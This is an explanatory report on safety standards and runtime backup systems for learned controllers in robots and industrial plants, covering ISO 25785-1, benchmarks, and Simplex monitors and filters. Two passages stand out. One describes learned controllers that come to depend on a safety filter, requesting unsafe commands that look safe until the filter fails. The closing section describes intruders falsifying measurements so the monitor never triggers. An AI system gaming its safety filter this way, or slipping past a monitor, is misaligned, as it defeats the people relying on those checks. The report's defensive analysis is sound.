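No published ISO standard covers the safety of industrial robots that have to balance, though ISO members have proposed one. According to BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial sites.

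ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage before a wider vote. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) reports that drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, which points to publication around mid-2028.

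The scope is limited to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out homes, robots whose speed and direction a person controls throughout, and loads such as acid or molten metal. Part 1 covers only the robot. A later Part 2 will cover its integration into an application, presumably including the layout of the site and the work around it.

Digit 5 will probably reach customers before either part is finished. Agility plans to expand in Europe early in 2027, when the EU Machinery Regulation takes effect, so assessors may have to judge a balancing robot without a standard written for it. Agility, NVIDIA and the component maker Novanta are helping to develop ISO 25785-1. They have practical experience that the committee needs, but they also have an interest in requirements their products can meet.

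One difficulty is measuring stability. MIT Technology Review reported that the Humanoid Study Group of the engineering association IEEE had identified falling as the main safety problem of humanoids. The group's final report, *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), has a separate chapter on stability. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* proposes that testing organisations define the measurements while ISO and others set rules for how a robot should behave when it becomes unstable. One measurement could be the hardest push from which a robot recovers. The model robot above, when standing still, could recover from a push that gave it a speed of up to 1.2 m/s.

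China is writing its own rules for robots. Robotics and Automation News (2026) describes a standard that requires a robot to enter a safe state, for example by freezing in place or slowly lowering its arms, when it loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation. Freezing is safe only if the robot's weight is over its feet, because a robot that locks its joints in mid-stride will fall.

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans to write mandatory national standards for humanoids, including standards for mechanical and electrical safety (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, Xinhua). The standards themselves will be written later. Meanwhile, the Chinese government wants to be able to deploy humanoids at a scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026.

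### What learned controllers can now do

Learned controllers are improving quickly. Google DeepMind's earlier Gemini Robotics models controlled only a humanoid's upper body for tabletop work, while Gemini Robotics 2 controls the whole body, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. In one task, the humanoid Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it in a bin on a lower shelf.

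Its dexterity is less impressive. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes the robots as still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks, and Humanoid.guide gives a company-reported success rate of 68.4% for one pick-up task.

In tests by the AI company Anthropic, general-purpose language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. *Robot-Use Agents* points to one likely reason, the long delays between a language model's commands. If a model took two seconds to respond, a balance error would grow about 500-fold. A faster controller therefore has to keep the robot upright, and the backup system has to guard against mistakes by both the controller and the language model.

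### Why task success is not a safety measure

A success rate counts finished tasks, not harm or the chance of harm, so it is not a safety measure. A robot can pack a part correctly while swinging its elbow past someone's face, and the trial still counts as a success. If the robot stops for a worker who has walked in front of it and then runs out of time, the trial may count as a failure even though the robot did the right thing.

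The two measures also differ greatly in scale. Suppose a robot packs one part a minute with 96% success. It fails 2.4 times an hour, and most of these failures are probably harmless, such as a part in the wrong slot. If only one failure in 1,000 endangered someone, dangerous failures would occur at a rate of 0.0024 per hour, or 2,400 times the PL d ceiling. Raising the success rate to 99.6% would cut failures tenfold, but the dangerous ones might not decrease if they had a different cause.

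Whether a robot's action is safe also depends on context, as with a robot arm holding a knife. In the GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the roboticist George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is safe into a mug but not onto someone's hand. A benchmark with no people in it cannot test whether a robot checks for the hand.

A robot can become more capable without gaining the sensors that safety needs. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of everyday challenges for robots says he had expected tasks such as inserting a key to require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence completed them with robots that used only cameras and had been trained on many demonstrations. However, a robot that can't measure force may be unable to detect how hard it is pressing on a person.

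Koetsier (2026) similarly argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that polished demonstrations show what a robot can do in ideal conditions but leave out the rare, confusing situations that determine whether it is safe. He cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who argues that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something has gone wrong earlier in its decisions.

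A 96% packing rate does not measure the risk of failure in those situations, so a safety trial would need to create them on purpose. Engineers could send a moving dummy toward the robot from different directions, in poor light, while it carries a full load or is mid-step. They would record the smallest distance, the force of any contact, the time to reach a stable position and every fall. Even 3,000 varied approaches without a failure would show only that the robot fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 such approaches.

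## How backup systems fail

A backup system consists of sensors, software and sometimes people, and any of them can fail at the same time as the learned controller. Most of the faults below predate machine learning and affect any automatic protection. Learned controllers make several of them more likely and add a new one, because a controller can learn to depend on the backup to intervene.

### Missed danger and needless intervention

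A monitor works from imperfect measurements, so it sometimes misses a danger and sometimes intervenes when there is none. Moving the monitor's threshold makes one of these mistakes rarer and the other more common.

In the tank example, the backup must act before the true level passes 9.25 m. Suppose the gauge's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and independent between readings. The learned controller normally keeps the level at 9.0 m, and the monitor takes a reading every 5 seconds.

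| Monitor's threshold | Chance that a reading misses a true level of 9.25 m | Needless interventions at 9.0 m |
|---|---|---|
| 9.25 m | 50% | one in 200 days |
| 9.15 m | 2.3% | about 1 an hour |
| 9.10 m | 0.13% | about 16 an hour |

A more precise gauge reduces both missed dangers and needless interventions. If the standard deviation is 2.5 cm and the threshold is 9.15 m, a reading misses the danger 0.003% of the time, and a needless intervention happens about once in 160 years. Waiting for two high readings in a row would also prevent most false alarms, but it takes another 5 seconds, in which the level can rise 0.25 m. To compensate, the threshold would have to drop to 8.9 m, which is below the normal operating level.

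Unnecessary interventions can be harmful as well as costly. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from six other countries, warns that false alarms from AI in operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment) can cause unnecessary shutdowns, distract operators and lead to further human error. Equipment that disconnects too early can also make conditions worse for the equipment still connected. For example, some Spanish power plants disconnected before the voltage reached the level they were required to withstand, which pushed the voltage higher for the rest.

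A monitor with perfect sensors can still act too late if its designers have miscalculated the recoverable set, which is the set of states from which the backup controller can recover. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) designed a backup system for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. The backup controller steers toward a point on the path 1 m ahead. To find its recoverable set, they simulated 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths.

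Starting from the states that Jäger and colleagues accepted, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m. They then tightened the monitor's limit by 0.05 m, the distance the robot can cover in one control cycle at top speed. In later simulations on a square track, however, the robot strayed 0.936 m, which was within the 1 m limit but used up 80% of the expected margin. They attribute this to the track's sharp turns, which created situations their analysis had not covered. Testing more random paths of the same kind might not have revealed the problem.

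Every alarm and trip involves this trade-off, with or without machine learning. A learned controller makes the trade-off harder if its reward is higher when the plant runs close to a limit. If the controller raised the tank's normal level from 9.0 to 9.05 m to save energy, a threshold of 9.15 m would produce 16 needless interventions an hour instead of one.

### One fault that defeats both controllers

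The section on certification estimates accidents by multiplying the number of demands by the probability that the backup fails. That probability is easy to underestimate if one fault can both cause the danger and disable the backup. To include such faults, let D be the number of times a year that the learned controller endangers the plant, q the probability that the backup then fails for an unrelated reason, and s the fraction of dangers whose cause also disables the backup:

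accidents per year ≈ D × [(1 − s)q + s]

The following figures are illustrative, with D = 12.

| Shared fraction, s | Backup's own failure probability, q | Accidents per year | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 83 years |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.132 | 8 years |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.121 | 8 years |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.024 | 42 years |

If 1% of faults affect both the controller and its backup, accidents are 11 times as frequent as they would be with no shared faults. Removing most of the shared faults then greatly reduces accidents, while making the backup itself ten times more reliable has almost no effect.

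The simplest way for the learned controller and the monitor to fail together is through a shared sensor, since a stuck gauge gives both the same wrong reading. An error in a shared model is harder to notice. If the training simulator and the calculation of the recoverable set both use a valve closing time that is too short, the learned controller will start to close the valve too late and the monitor will not intervene.

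A backup controller can fail if it shares a computer with the learned controller, because the computer can crash or overheat. In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) ran a neural network and a conventional controller together on a small self-driving car. The extra work heated the car's computer above 70°C, where its processor slows down. The researchers moved some of the work to another computer over Wi-Fi, but the added delay forced the car to drive more slowly. The car had to make each steering decision before it travelled 9 cm, so a delay of 0.13 seconds limited it to about 0.7 m/s.

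Running the backup on a separate computer avoids competition for the processor but adds a connection that can fail. The humanoid robot Digit fell because it lost contact with its external safety controller.

### Isolation on one chip

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes a compromise that puts both controllers on one chip but isolates them from each other. A program called a hypervisor divides the computer into two virtual machines. The learned controller runs in one, under the general-purpose operating system Linux. The monitor and the backup controller run in the other, and only that machine reads the safety-related sensors and commands the motors.

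Each domain has its own processor cores and memory. The hypervisor also reserves part of the shared memory's capacity for each domain, so a busy neural network cannot slow the monitor down. If the hypervisor detects abnormal behaviour in one domain, it can shut that domain down and restore a trusted copy. Three of the seven researchers report owning shares in the company that makes the hypervisor.

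The first test of the design used a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that balances on the end of a rotating arm. A small neural network sent a command every 4 milliseconds. The monitor evaluated xᵀPx, the ellipsoid expression used in early Simplex systems, and switched to a conventional controller when the value reached 1. It returned control to the network once the value fell below 0.1. After a hard push, the network began to lose control of the rod, and the conventional controller regained it.

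The monitor also switches if the network's command is late. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest reply took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. A slightly slower one would have caused a needless switch, but not a fall.

The pendulum's monitor checked only the current state, so a bad command could in principle carry the rod out of the recoverable set before the next check. The researchers avoided predicting the next state to save computing time. They considered the risk small because the ellipsoid the monitor used covered much less than the true recoverable set, and no such failure occurred in their tests.

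The other test used a rover that drove itself along a 20 m course through corridors. A laser scanner measured distances ten times a second. As the rover approached a wall or an obstacle, the backup limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the backup triggered a stop within one scan.

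The researchers also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more than usual, but the backup limited its speed near the walls and the rover finished the course without a collision. This is encouraging, though a real attacker could change the commands in other ways.

The rover's design is still weak at the sides. The researchers made the side zones small because the corridor was only about 2 m wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They judged this acceptable because the network's output could not exceed 1 m/s. Protection at the sides therefore relied partly on the learned controller's 1 m/s limit, which the simulated attack removed.

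The learned controller and the monitor also used the same laser scanner. If the scanner measured a wall as farther away than it was, neither would react. The researchers recommend adding a check for sensor faults. A second sensor that works on a different principle would also help. Both domains ran versions of the same Linux system, so one programming error could affect both. A fault in the hypervisor could also affect both.

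NVIDIA's IGX Thor, the computer in Digit 5, isolates its safety processor further. But that processor still shares a module with the main processors, so overheating, water or a hard impact could disable them all.

Engineers have worried about shared faults since long before machine learning, and the rule separating control from safety in process plants exists to prevent them. Machine learning adds a new source of shared faults if the monitor is a neural network trained on the same data as the controller, because both may fail to recognise the same unusual situation.

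### Unstable switching

Two controllers that are each stable can make a plant unstable if they take turns. Suppose a plant has a temperature error and a pressure error. At each step, controller A removes the pressure error but leaves a temperature error twice as large as the pressure error was. Controller B does the reverse. If either runs alone for two steps, both errors disappear. If they alternate, the error doubles at every step:

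| Step | Controller in charge | Temperature error | Pressure error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | B | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | A | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 8 |

The standard remedy is a dwell time, the minimum time a controller must stay in control before the next switch. In this example, two steps are enough. A Simplex system applies the dwell time only to the backup controller, because the monitor must always be able to take control away from the learned one.

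Jäger and colleagues set the dwell time to 12.45 seconds, the longest their backup controller had needed to settle the robot back on its path. At the backup's top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot covers 6.2 m in that time, which is most of one side of the square track. Simulations on that track showed a drawback of this long dwell time. The team trained one learned controller fully, stopped another's training early to make it unsafe, and ran each combination 30 times.

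| Controller on the square track | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Backup alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Fully trained controller alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Fully trained controller with backup system | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Undertrained controller alone | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Undertrained controller with backup system | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |

The backup system kept both learned controllers within the 1 m limit, which neither met alone. But the fully trained controller lost all of its speed advantage, and the combination strayed farther from the path than the backup did alone. The backup alone would have been the better choice on this track. On a gently curved track, the monitor hardly intervened, and the combination was about 9% faster than the backup.

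Jäger and colleagues suggest an average dwell time, which allows some quick switches if the average time between switches is long enough. They also propose several backup controllers for different situations. The robot could then leave a slow, cautious backup sooner, but the monitor would have more kinds of switches to check.

### Smoother corrections

Safety filters can cause chattering, in which the learned controller drives the plant toward a limit, the filter pushes it back, and the cycle repeats rapidly. Chattering can wear out the actuators, and it can also push the plant past the limit. The filter's guarantee depends on its model's errors staying within known bounds, and rapid changes in the commands may produce effects that engineers did not measure when they built the model.

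Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, trace part of the problem to the filter's short view. An ordinary filter of this type plans a safe path several steps ahead but minimises only its next correction. It may therefore wait until the plant is very close to a limit and then correct it sharply. Their version predicts what the learned controller will ask for over the next M steps and minimises the total correction:

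minimise the sum of w_j × ‖u_L(x_j) − u_j‖² for j = 0 to M − 1

Here x_j is the predicted state j steps ahead, u_L(x_j) is the command the learned controller would give in that state, u_j is the filter's command, and w_j is the weight on that step. A large correction in the near future now counts against the plan, so the filter makes small corrections earlier. The safety limits do not change.

On a real Crazyflie drone with M = 10, the average size of the oscillation near the limit fell from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. An older method penalises every rapid change in the commands, which also alters safe, quick manoeuvres. The newer filter leaves those manoeuvres unchanged, but it runs the learned controller several extra times in each cycle.

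Ramakrishna and colleagues tried to avoid abrupt switches by mixing the two commands. They cite earlier work on pacemakers, in which a sudden jump from 65 to 120 heartbeats a minute could make a patient dizzy. On their small car, the steering command was

u = W_L × u_L + W_C × u_C, with W_L + W_C = 1

where u_L came from the neural network and u_C from a conventional lane-following program. A reinforcement-learning algorithm chose the weights. It gave the network about 95% of the weight on straight sections and 80% in curves. The car left the track 60% less often than with the network alone.

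The researchers acknowledge that mixing the two controllers' commands suits only limits that a system may briefly break. A mixture can be worse than either command. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average goes straight into it. A learning algorithm also chose the weights for the mixture, and in situations it had not explored, it sometimes chose badly and the car left the track.

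Control engineers knew about unstable switching before they used neural networks. A household thermostat avoids it by turning the heating on and off at slightly different temperatures. Learning contributes to the problem when a controller keeps pushing the system toward a limit because its training did not account for the safety filter.

### Learned controllers that rely on the backup

If a learned controller trains without its backup, each intervention puts the plant into a situation that the controller did not bring about and may not have encountered in training. Training with the backup avoids this but can make the controller depend on the backup. Suppose the backup is a filter that always trims a tank's inflow to a safe rate, and the reward depends only on the resulting flow. A controller that always requests full flow then earns the same reward as one that requests the right flow. The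 controller requesting full flow appears safe in every test until the filter fails.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, try to make the backup less necessary. Their method starts with a controller that already performs well but is sometimes unsafe:

1. The controller runs with its backup, and the software records every command, including the backup's corrections.
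2. The network trains on these records, so it learns to make the corrections itself.
3. The first two steps repeat until a batch of runs contains no interventions.
4. An optimiser adjusts the recorded runs to resemble the original controller's behaviour as closely as safety allows, and the network trains again on the result.

The fourth step matters because a network that only copies a cautious backup loses some of its performance. Zhou and colleagues also derive an upper limit on what interventions can cost. For a task of H steps that each cost between 0 and 1,

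extra cost ≤ ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

where ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions in a run. Suppose H is 100 and the probabilities are 5%, 1% and 0.1%. The three terms are then 5, 0.99 and 4.95. Runs with three or more interventions contribute almost as much to the limit as the first term does, although only one run in 1,000 has that many.

In one test, a simulated car with a weak engine had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit at the top. The original controller took 83.8 time steps on average but broke the limit. After the network copied the backup's corrections, it took 89.3 time steps. With the fourth step of the repair added, it took 84.9, only 1.3% more than the original, and stayed within the limit in these runs without any interventions.

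The repaired controller still needs its backup. Each batch in this test had 20 runs, so a batch with no interventions is consistent with a true intervention rate of up to about 14%.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, take the opposite approach and keep the filter in place throughout training and use. Many researchers had thought that this would hold the learned controller back. Oh and colleagues prove that it need not. With enough training, the controller and filter together can perform as well as the best possible safe controller. The main assumptions are:

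- Training always starts in a state from which the plant can stay safe.
- The plant, the reward and the filter do not change over time, and the rewards have an upper and a lower limit.
- The filter is perfect. It blocks every command that would take the plant out of the largest possible safe set and leaves every other command unchanged.
- The learning algorithm would also succeed without a filter, and the same filter stays in place after training.

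Some of these assumptions don't hold in real plants. Valves slow down and equipment fouls, so a filter that was perfect on the first day may not be a year later. For complicated plants, nobody can calculate the largest safe set exactly. The standard method works for at most about six variables, according to Oh and colleagues.

They tested two practical filters on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. In one task, a car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. Both filters used the same learned backup controller but checked commands differently:

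| Filter | How it checks a command | Safety violations in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based | Simulates the command and then the backup, and accepts it only if the car reaches a safe state such as a stop | None in either task |
| Value-based | Asks a neural network whether the state is safe | Some, but fewer than both methods without a filter |

Each method had five training runs per task. With either filter, final performance matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. The rollout-based filter also sped up training in the circle task, probably because the car spent less time on attempts that ended at the wall.

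The rollout-based filter accepts only commands with a confirmed way to stop. It may still reject some that a better backup could have handled, so it isn't the theorem's perfect filter. It had no violations in these tests, but that result depends on an accurate simulation, and the car was itself simulated. The value-based filter is closer to what engineers could use on a plant too complicated to simulate in every cycle, and its violations show that the proof does not extend to an approximate filter.

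The theorem covers the controller and filter as a pair, so it does not prevent the controller from becoming dependent on the filter. Because the reward depends on the filtered command, training does not penalise unsafe proposals. A filter that has to correct the controller in every cycle is in continuous use and must meet the stricter hourly limits on dangerous failures. Designers can discourage this dependence by reducing the reward for each intervention, as the training for the microgrid controller in BC-Simplex did. They can also run the controller in a simulator with the filter switched off and count the violations. This fault comes from learning, because an ordinary controller does not adapt its behaviour to the filter's corrections.

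### Operators who are out of practice

When the backup is a person, good automation can make the backup less reliable by giving that person less practice. An operator who used to adjust a valve every day may now do it only when the learned controller fails. In a plant with five shift teams and four takeovers a year, each team would handle a real takeover about once every 15 months, probably in unusual conditions.

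CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may overlook safety information that the AI has missed. They present these as risks to manage and don't measure how quickly skills fade or how long staff need to take over, so a company has to measure both in its own control room.

False alarms make a slow response more likely. In the tank example, a threshold of 9.15 m produced about one needless intervention an hour. If each one alerted an operator and a real danger arose once a month, the operator would receive about 700 false alarms for every real one.

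The operator may also rely on the same faulty sensor as the software. At Texas City, a faulty level gauge misled the workers. The agencies recommend written procedures for taking over from an AI system and training staff to check its output against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

Regular practice is the most direct remedy. Operators can run the plant by hand on a schedule, preferably with a difficult moment or a simulated fault included. Engineers can time these exercises and set the alarm early enough for a slow response rather than an average one. If the plant changes too fast for an operator to respond in time, a conventional controller has to take over first, and the operator can follow.

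Pilots, drivers and plant operators faced this problem with earlier automation. Learned controllers make it worse because their choices can be unexpected, as at Yokkaichi, and hard to explain. Someone who takes over from one may first have to work out why the plant is in its current state.

### Intruders

The calculations so far assume that failures happen by chance. An intruder can choose the worst moment and disable the controller and the backup together, so a low failure rate for each offers little reassurance. The intruder may not need to tamper with the backup at all, because falsified measurements can keep the monitor from activating it.

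CISA and its partners list manipulation of an AI system's data, models or software among the main risks, and warn that it can bypass safety measures. They also point out that ordinary security still applies, including access control, encryption and records of who changed what. Their recommendations for plants include:

- sending data out of the control network for AI to use, without giving the AI system a permanent connection into the network
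- keeping a way to return every AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control
- limiting how far AI can control equipment without a person involved
- requiring vendors to disclose the AI in their products and let operators switch it off
- protecting network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents, which would help an attacker plan

The agencies add that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for such equipment.

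One-way data transfer works for software in advisory mode. A closed-loop controller has to send commands back, so it needs either a place inside the control network or a narrow, protected route into it. Google's cloud-based cooling controller had such a route, protected by the on-site check. Likewise, the advice to keep a person involved can work for a distillation column, but not for an inverter that has to respond within milliseconds.

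The most robust protection against false data is a device that does not use the data. A spring-loaded relief valve responds directly to pressure, and a float switch wired to a pump responds directly to the water level, so neither needs a network connection. For quantities that no simple device can limit, a monitor can compare measurements that should agree. If a tank's inlet valve is open, its outlet is shut and the reported level has not changed for a minute, at least one reading is wrong. An intruder who controls all the readings could make them agree, so at least one should reach the monitor by a separate route.

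Attacks on industrial equipment predate learned control, but learning increases the exposure because it brings in training data, model files, large software libraries and often a connection to an outside supplier. An intruder could also use the operating data collected to train the controller to plan a more precise attack on the plant.
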